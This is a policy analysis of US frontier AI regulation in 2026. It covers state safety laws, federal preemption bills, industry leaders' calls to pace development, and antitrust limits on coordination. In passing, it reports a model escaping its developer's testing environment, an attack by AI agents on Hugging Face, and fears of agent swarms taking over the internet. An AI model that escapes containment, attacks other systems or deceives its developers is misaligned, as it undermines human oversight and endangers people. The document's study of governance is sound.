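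Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers would escape most of the duties. The computing threshold also has a gap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

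A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects the model's weights, and how it decides whether to use a model internally. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of the model's release.

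California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. This is the main difference from the September accord, whose signatories face no outside penalty. The risk of a penalty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

The two states differ most on how quickly a company must report a serious incident. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White call this a marked departure from California's rule in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

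Many alarming events would not count as incidents under the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as an injury, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, complained that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. If a model escaped this way without hurting or deceiving anyone, the event might never appear in a report to a state.

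SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Illinois has similar protections. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty probably matters less to them than the publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

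A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and keep a register of large developers and their owners. It may also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has stricter checks on large developers, which must hire independent auditors.

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The lack of penalties in California could mean that companies are complying, or that the state has few ways to detect violations. More evidence should come in 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance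 well beyond the state.

### The moratorium and the December order

The first major attempt at preemption came before any of these laws existed. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium contained no federal safety duties to replace the state rules it would have blocked. Negotiators tried shortening it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

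Trump tried again with Executive Order 14365. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and, as far as the law allowed, to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

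The funding threat is limited because an agency can add conditions to a grant only where Congress has left room for them. The task force also needs a legal argument, and the obvious one is the interstate-commerce objection that Trump raised in the order. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state proposals impose costs outside the state that far outweigh their local benefits.

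The leading precedent makes such a case hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to treat a law as suspect simply because it changed how businesses operated elsewhere. A challenger could still argue that a law's burdens clearly exceed its benefits. But a court would then have to weigh the burden of publishing a safety framework against the value of avoiding a catastrophe, and judges are reluctant to make such comparisons. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 as of early December 2026, though KPMG warned companies that challenges under the order were possible.

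### What Congress might put in place of state law

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework for AI, which asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal regulator. States would have kept general laws, such as those against fraud, but lost their rules on frontier models, with little to replace them. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, found that Texas, Maryland and Georgia had passed the most AI laws over five years. Texas and Georgia have Republican legislatures, so the White House can't count on Republican states to welcome preemption.

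In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more substantial proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate specifically how companies develop AI models. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it.

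The word "development" was the problem, because a state could have kept a law on how companies offer chatbots to children, but perhaps not one that required changes to a chatbot's training. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner, for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft would also have displaced a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. The draft's main duties for frontier developers did not include an equivalent, so apparently neither law would have required those summaries.

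On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards and to have an independent audit every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by an organization that the Commerce Department licenses. These requirements go well beyond SB 53, under which the company alone decides how good its framework is.

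The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds in any other way. This would limit the administration, which has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model.

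In exchange, states would lose authority over disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since it isn't among those three subjects.

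The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The summary makes clear that the sponsors mean to displace SB 53, but the word "new" is a weak point because a court might decide that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

A more serious problem is that the preemption covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers that pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose a small company trained a model below that threshold that turned out to be good at designing pathogens. The bill would not require the company to disclose anything, and California could not require it to disclose how it managed that risk. California's legislators thought they might need another law for exactly this case. Federal officials could not easily fix the problem, because the bill lets them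 raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Senators have discussed overriding state AI laws in exchange for tougher federal rules. A September draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would combine the override with a duty of care for AI companies and government power to block unsafe models.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it | Status in early December 2026 |
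|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years and later five | Nothing | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Nothing directly; lawsuits and loss of funds are possible | Nothing yet | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulation of AI development | Little for frontier models | A recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulation of model development, for three years | Federal frontier duties, but gaps elsewhere | The FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions |
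| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Stronger federal duties for frontier developers; nothing for smaller ones | In House committees |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block models | A draft |

### Whether to wait for a federal rule

Supporters of a single national rule say companies should not have to follow different duties in different states for the same model. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Each additional state can add new definitions, forms and legal work. Another objection is that people in Ohio get models shaped by California's rules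 but cannot vote for the legislators who write them. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* adds that published reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities, though a federal disclosure law would raise the same problem.

The patchwork of state laws is much less of a problem for frontier models than the term suggests. Only three states have laws on frontier models, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center called the three laws together "a coherent compliance regime". A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at risk, will generally meet both California's and New York's deadlines. The Institute for Family Studies counted 276 enacted state AI bills, but that larger count can mislead here because it includes budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated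 child abuse material, neither of which sets testing requirements for frontier models.

Advocates of a single rule can reply that the states agree only for now. A fourth state could demand a licence or set a different threshold, and companies would have to comply or leave. This is a fair reason for Congress to act before the laws diverge, but a weaker one for removing the existing laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

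Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act would displace state law immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The Commerce Department would have 180 days just to write the minimum standards for safety frameworks. The group also says the bill would let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. This is true of ordinary releases, but it does not account for the Commerce Secretary's emergency power.

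The sponsors say they have already limited preemption to subjects their bill covers. This persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft and now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The limit doesn't address the complaint about timing. Congress could address it fairly simply by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one takes effect, and by limiting preemption to the developers that the federal law covers. The Institute for Law & AI similarly recommended narrowing the June draft's preemption and somewhat strengthening its federal powers.

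### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Both chambers are very unlikely to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they don't, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a competing bipartisan safety law, which Jacobs' office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

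Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. A deal would combine the preemption Trump wants with the enforceable duties Democrats want. Neither side can pass a law without the other, since Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A plain moratorium has almost no chance in a Congress with more Democrats than the one that rejected it 99 to 1.

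Delay in Congress favors the states because New York's RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress begins. By the time members vote on any bill, large developers will already be reporting to New York.

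## What officials and technology leaders argue

The president and the heads of the leading AI companies openly disagreed about safeguards in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days later, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

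Nearly everyone involved had something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Trump's party faced midterm elections seven weeks later. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that some critics thought the calls to slow down were meant to please investors. Both sides' statements are good evidence of what people want from the government, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

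### Trump, Vance and Sacks against new rules

Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* that Trump said the United States leads every other country in AI "by a lot". Trump argued that limits on the technology would throw that lead away and please only China. He also called rules unnecessary because a "STRONG AND SMART" president can deal with any company that goes wrong. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He concluded that AI needs no other control and told voters not to "kill the Golden Goose".

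The example of Anthropic undercuts the conclusion, because a president who makes a company withdraw a model is regulating case by case. Trump and Amodei therefore agree that the government may sometimes stop a company, but disagree about whether it should do so under rules published in advance.

Later that month, at the United Nations, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) wrote in the opinion article *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump signed the September accord four days after the article appeared, so his position evidently left room for voluntary promises.

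Vice President JD Vance was more guarded. He told reporters on 14 September that Americans shouldn't "be scared of anything", but also that the administration had concerns about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly during an arms race with China. He found it "a little bit weird" that frontier companies were begging for regulation, and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse". His worry is a form of the regulatory capture argument, and it is a good reason to read the companies' proposals closely, but a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

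David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, made the most developed case against federal review, arguing that a system of government approval is the wrong tool. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, relayed his point that a company that thinks it is moving too fast can slow down without anyone's permission. Sacks also holds that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He argues that if developers fail and somebody is hurt, product liability should make them pay.

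Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that the European Union will apply strict product liability rules from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. This would remove one of the main obstacles to suing an AI company. The limits of liability in a catastrophe would remain, and American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". If Sacks wants liability to replace a regulator, legislators or judges will first have to decide that question.

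In October, Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the California and New York laws. Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". This disagreement is much smaller than the one between Trump and Amodei, and legislators could narrow it by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test.

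### What Amodei, Altman, Musk and Microsoft ask for

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In January, according to Puel's (2026) *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he already thought AI could threaten human survival but believed slowing down was essentially impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. In June, Anthropic proposed a law that went beyond disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, its main provisions would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days and, within six months of the rules taking effect, hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

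Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. His argument has four premises:

- Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.
- The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, was a warning. Agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could do catastrophic damage.
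- Commercial competition makes companies less careful.
- Extra time would be useful now. In 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one would behave. Today's models offer plenty to study.

Amodei concluded that companies should pace their work, by which he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have, not halting training. His argument depends most on people learning something during the extra time, because otherwise a delay only postpones the danger. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The warning is serious because he has access to unreleased models, but he offered it as a worry rather than a calculated forecast.

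In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company, much the same access as employees have, and he wants governments to require this of other frontier companies. He wants legal support for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to verification.

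On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier AI generally. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relayed a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days.

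Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) objected that such rules would give regulators more power over frontier models and let the government decide which ones reach the market. The rules would certainly give regulators more power. The concern about market access applies more to licensing than to the speed limit, which restricts how a company uses its model in its own research. A waiting period also ends on a known date, whereas an applicant for a license may never get one.

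Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But he asked for less from Washington. He said companies would need help with "international coordination", which is a request for diplomacy rather than a new domestic regulator.

Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's proposal, and Boak counted him among the executives who wanted greater government oversight. Musk has asked for it for years. He signed the 2023 letter, which said governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to a pause, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. That bill is probably the best guide to the kind of law he would accept, since it would have required safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then signed the September accord, which gives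 the government no such role.

Microsoft responded on 14 September by publishing a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI. The code is self-regulation and requires nothing from the government.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the main dissenter in the industry. He opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay appeared, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, wrote that he and Amodei had been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Huang could sign the September accord without contradicting himself because it does not limit how fast anyone builds.

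| | Request to the government | Who would set the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Add no standing rules; let the president step in when needed | Companies, subject to the president's judgment |
| Vance | Regulate carefully, and be suspicious of what companies propose | Not specified |
| Sacks | Create no approval system; rely on product liability | Companies, under the threat of lawsuits |
| Amodei | Require assessments, tests, evaluators and waiting periods; allow rivals to coordinate; negotiate with other countries | Congress for the minimum duties; companies for the technical detail |
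| Altman | Help with international coordination | Mainly companies at home, and governments between countries |
| Musk | Oversee AI more closely | Government and companies, in an unspecified mix |
| Microsoft's code | Nothing | Microsoft |

The executives described in headlines as "calling for regulation" want different things. A law that met all of Amodei's requests would go well beyond Altman's. Most of Amodei's requests would also remain unmet under a treaty with China that satisfied Altman.

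### Supporters and critics of self-regulation

Not everyone in the industry shares the largest companies' views. In the second week of October, founders and investors at Tech Week in San Francisco praised the White House's hands-off approach. ABC News found that they expected it to raise profits for companies that build AI for defense and security. At an investing event, Kyle Stanford of the research firm PitchBook said the government was allocating $1 trillion to defense, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI.

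This argument is about returns on investment and doesn't address whether the most capable models are safe. Many of the founders also hoped to sell to the government, so they didn't want it to leave them alone entirely. A better argument for their position is that lawyers and auditors cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost Google, although the revenue test in the state laws exempts almost all start-ups from the main duties. The rules would mostly affect those firms indirectly, for example if a supplier released a model later than planned.

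David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, argued the opposite in the same week. He called the September accord "no substitute for hard law" and said it left companies a lot of freedom. His former job makes him worth listening to on how companies behave under pressure, though former employees can have grievances.

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Barack Obama, wants a way to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public. Self-regulation can't ensure this by itself. A company's directors answer to its shareholders, but much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside the company, who have no vote when safety and profit conflict.

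Defenders of self-regulation can argue that companies already have a reason to prevent ordinary faults that customers notice, because they can lose customers and face lawsuits. That pressure is less effective against rare disasters, because a company can cut corners for years without having one and will look more efficient than its careful competitors in the meantime. Wheeler's point shows why somebody outside the company should have authority over safety, although it does not show that a particular agency would use that authority well.

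### Competition with China

Trump relies most on the argument about China. The full argument is that American rules slow American companies while Chinese companies do not slow down, so China catches up or takes the lead, and that a world in which China leads is worse than one in which American AI is somewhat less safe.

Amodei accepted most of this in January, and he still says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he now argues that American companies can slow down a little because they are ahead. He wants to protect that lead with export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so that the United States could give up part of its lead for safety without losing all of it.

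This works only if the delay is shorter than the American lead over China. Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would not be. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". Contrary to Trump, he concludes that the United States should pause research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. If China refused, American companies would resume work, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

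One weakness of Lifland's plan is that a pause gives China time to catch up before anybody knows whether it will agree to a deal. The two countries would also need a way to detect secret training runs. Still, some cooperation has begun, with White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps, which suggest that even this administration sees some dangers that competition can't address.

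Altman replies that if an American company loses control of a model, Americans may be the first to suffer, however far behind China is. Trump could fairly respond that a Chinese company might also lose control of a model, and that no act of Congress would prevent it. That risk is a reason to seek an international agreement, but not to have fewer safeguards at home.

The China argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A year's halt would help a competitor that kept working. Publishing a safety plan or giving evaluators access to training records takes staff time and may expose secrets, but it need not delay a model by months. Trump's posts reject limits in general without distinguishing between the two. To use the China argument against disclosure, audits and incident reports, he would need evidence of how much time those duties would take, and he gave none.

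### Whether law can keep up

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislatures move more slowly on bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which has been in committee since July. The six companies and Trump, by contrast, went from public disagreement to a signed accord in about two weeks.

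Opponents of regulation argue that AI develops so quickly that a detailed law will be out of date before it takes effect. Robinson argued that this speed is a reason not to wait for a disaster before starting to legislate. He said that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks", so several more capable models may be on the market by the time a country that waits has finished its law.

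A law that relies on a fixed threshold of computing power can become outdated. It will miss capable models that took little computing to train. As chips get cheaper, it will also cover more and more companies far from the frontier, which is the problem Sacks raised in October. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what a model can do instead of on computing power, The Decoder reported.

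In other fast-moving fields, Congress puts the goal in a statute and lets an agency update the details. This gives the agency more discretion, which worries those who expect it to misuse its power. Voluntary commitments avoid that problem and are quicker to adopt, but a company can weaken them just as quickly, so their speed is an advantage only while the company wants to be careful.

### Expertise and commercial pressure

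Sacks's view that safety is up to developers has a sound basis. Their engineers know how a model was trained and where it tends to fail, and the government has trouble hiring such people on CAISI's small budget. Inspectors who understand less than the people they inspect may demand useless paperwork and miss the real danger.

People who know about a danger aren't always free to act on it, though. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Theirs is one side of an employment dispute, but it illustrates how a company can waste its experts' knowledge if they are afraid to speak or if managers overrule them.

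Embedded evaluators are meant to provide expertise without dependence on the companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would see how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its promises and report incidents. Anthropic says it has begun working with some. To prevent companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the June framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. Anthropic's voluntary version lacks this safeguard unless someone other than Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

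Amodei and some of his harshest critics agree about commercial pressure. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), quoted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom with approval, and added that a few companies racing for customers and investment was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to sell its shares. Anthropic would therefore keep its lead if it persuaded everyone to slow down.

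Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the race to the top. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But the evidence is his own recollection, and the mechanism should work best for practices that are inexpensive to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

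Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives a rough idea of how much a company will do for safety on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) called 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that after recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law, would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he said was needed. Neither total is a forecast of the real delay, because researchers would keep working during each wait and could use older models.

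The gap between the two figures is about what the commercial-pressure argument predicts. Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait alone, but wants a 90-day wait only if its competitors must accept it too. Sacks would say that Anthropic is unwilling to act on its convictions. He has a point, especially since its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the wait, so caution did not seem to alarm investors. But one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a 90-day wait would cost. Anthropic also said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait.

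### Who has the right to decide

Karpf's main objection is to Amodei's power. He asked why the head of one company, even a sincere one, or the industry as a whole should set the pace of a technology that affects everyone. Karpf wants people to take the essay "just seriously enough" to stop trusting its author with so much power. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave time for public debate.

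Trump's claim to be the only necessary guardrail can be read as an answer to the same question, and one version of it is reasonable. Voters elected him, not Amodei or Altman. A president can act within hours, and the public knows whom to blame if he gets it wrong. A regulator with several commissioners and long procedures is harder to hold responsible.

This answer is weak because it depends on the judgment of one person, the current president. A company that had satisfied Trump would have no assurance of satisfying his successor. Voters can't easily judge secret decisions about models they have never seen, and they can reject a president only every four years. An election gives a president authority to carry out laws and propose new ones, but written rules are still necessary, just as aircraft would still need safety standards if a president took an interest in aviation.

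The September accord has an even weaker claim to legitimacy, because six executives and a president agreed to it at a lunch and no legislature voted on it. Legislation by Congress has the best claim, because members from the whole country must debate it in public and can change it later. The best reply is that Congress has not managed to pass anything, and when the government leaves a question undecided, the companies decide it. Congress's inaction makes interim steps by companies and presidents easier to defend, but it does not give either of them a reason to resist a law once Congress is ready to pass one.

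### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Amodei's plan has a legal problem because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding against each other on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defense that competition itself is harmful.

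On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need more than similar statements to win, because courts look for evidence that competitors actually made a deal. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for new laws. An executive who publicly invites rivals to slow down, and whose rivals each publicly agree, takes more risk than one who only asks Congress for a rule.

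Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because "safety work" covers very different activities. Two companies are unlikely to face antitrust trouble for warning each other about a new way to bypass a model's protections. But if they agreed not to train larger models before next summer, they would be limiting production in the way the Sherman Act is meant to stop. Altman's remark fits the sharing of warnings, while Amodei's plan eventually requires something like the agreement on training.

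Lawfare examined a coordinated pause because it raises the antitrust problem most sharply. The article quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This conditional offer is hard to carry out without some understanding between the companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had found that people inside the companies feared that working together on safety would bring antitrust scrutiny, and that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what was allowed.

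The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei reportedly wants a narrow waiver. Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) also rejected the request, calling it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposing their own structure for safety talks.

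Sacks's point about permission is strongest on antitrust. Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic's waiting period shows. It becomes an obstacle only when each company insists that the others slow down too. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring all of them to wait, because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with each other.

Companies also have options short of a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller found more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through options that differ in legal protection and oversight. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense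 against antitrust claims.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes using state authority to make safety cooperation between AI companies legal. Under a doctrine that dates from 1943, federal antitrust law does not apply to certain restraints on competition that a state imposes. Private companies get this protection only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises what they do. California could in principle authorize AI companies to agree on a waiting period, but it would need officials who understood the agreement well enough to reject a bad one. Congress could remove this option by preempting state law.

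Trump's signature on the September accord does not give the companies antitrust immunity. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful unless Congress has authorized them to give it. The companies' promise to meet regularly and write common standards for monitoring and audits is probably safe, because companies in many industries write technical standards together. The risk would rise if they used the same meetings to discuss release dates or the size of training runs.

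In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government considers harmless, and the government could withdraw it more easily than an exemption if companies abused it. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought, because a regulator's promise not to sue binds only the regulator.

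## When a weak or captured regulator is worse than none

Vance suspects that the companies' request for regulation is a "Trojan horse." His suspicion fits an old argument in economics that a regulator captured by the industry it supervises can leave the public worse off than no regulator would. Capture is one form of government failure, in which a public intervention does more harm than the original problem. Few economists doubt that capture happens, but they disagree about how common it is and how bad it has to be before people are better off without the regulator.

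### Stigler on why industries want regulation

George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments have a power to coerce people that companies lack, so an industry has good reason to want that power on its side. It might seek cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or official price-fixing.

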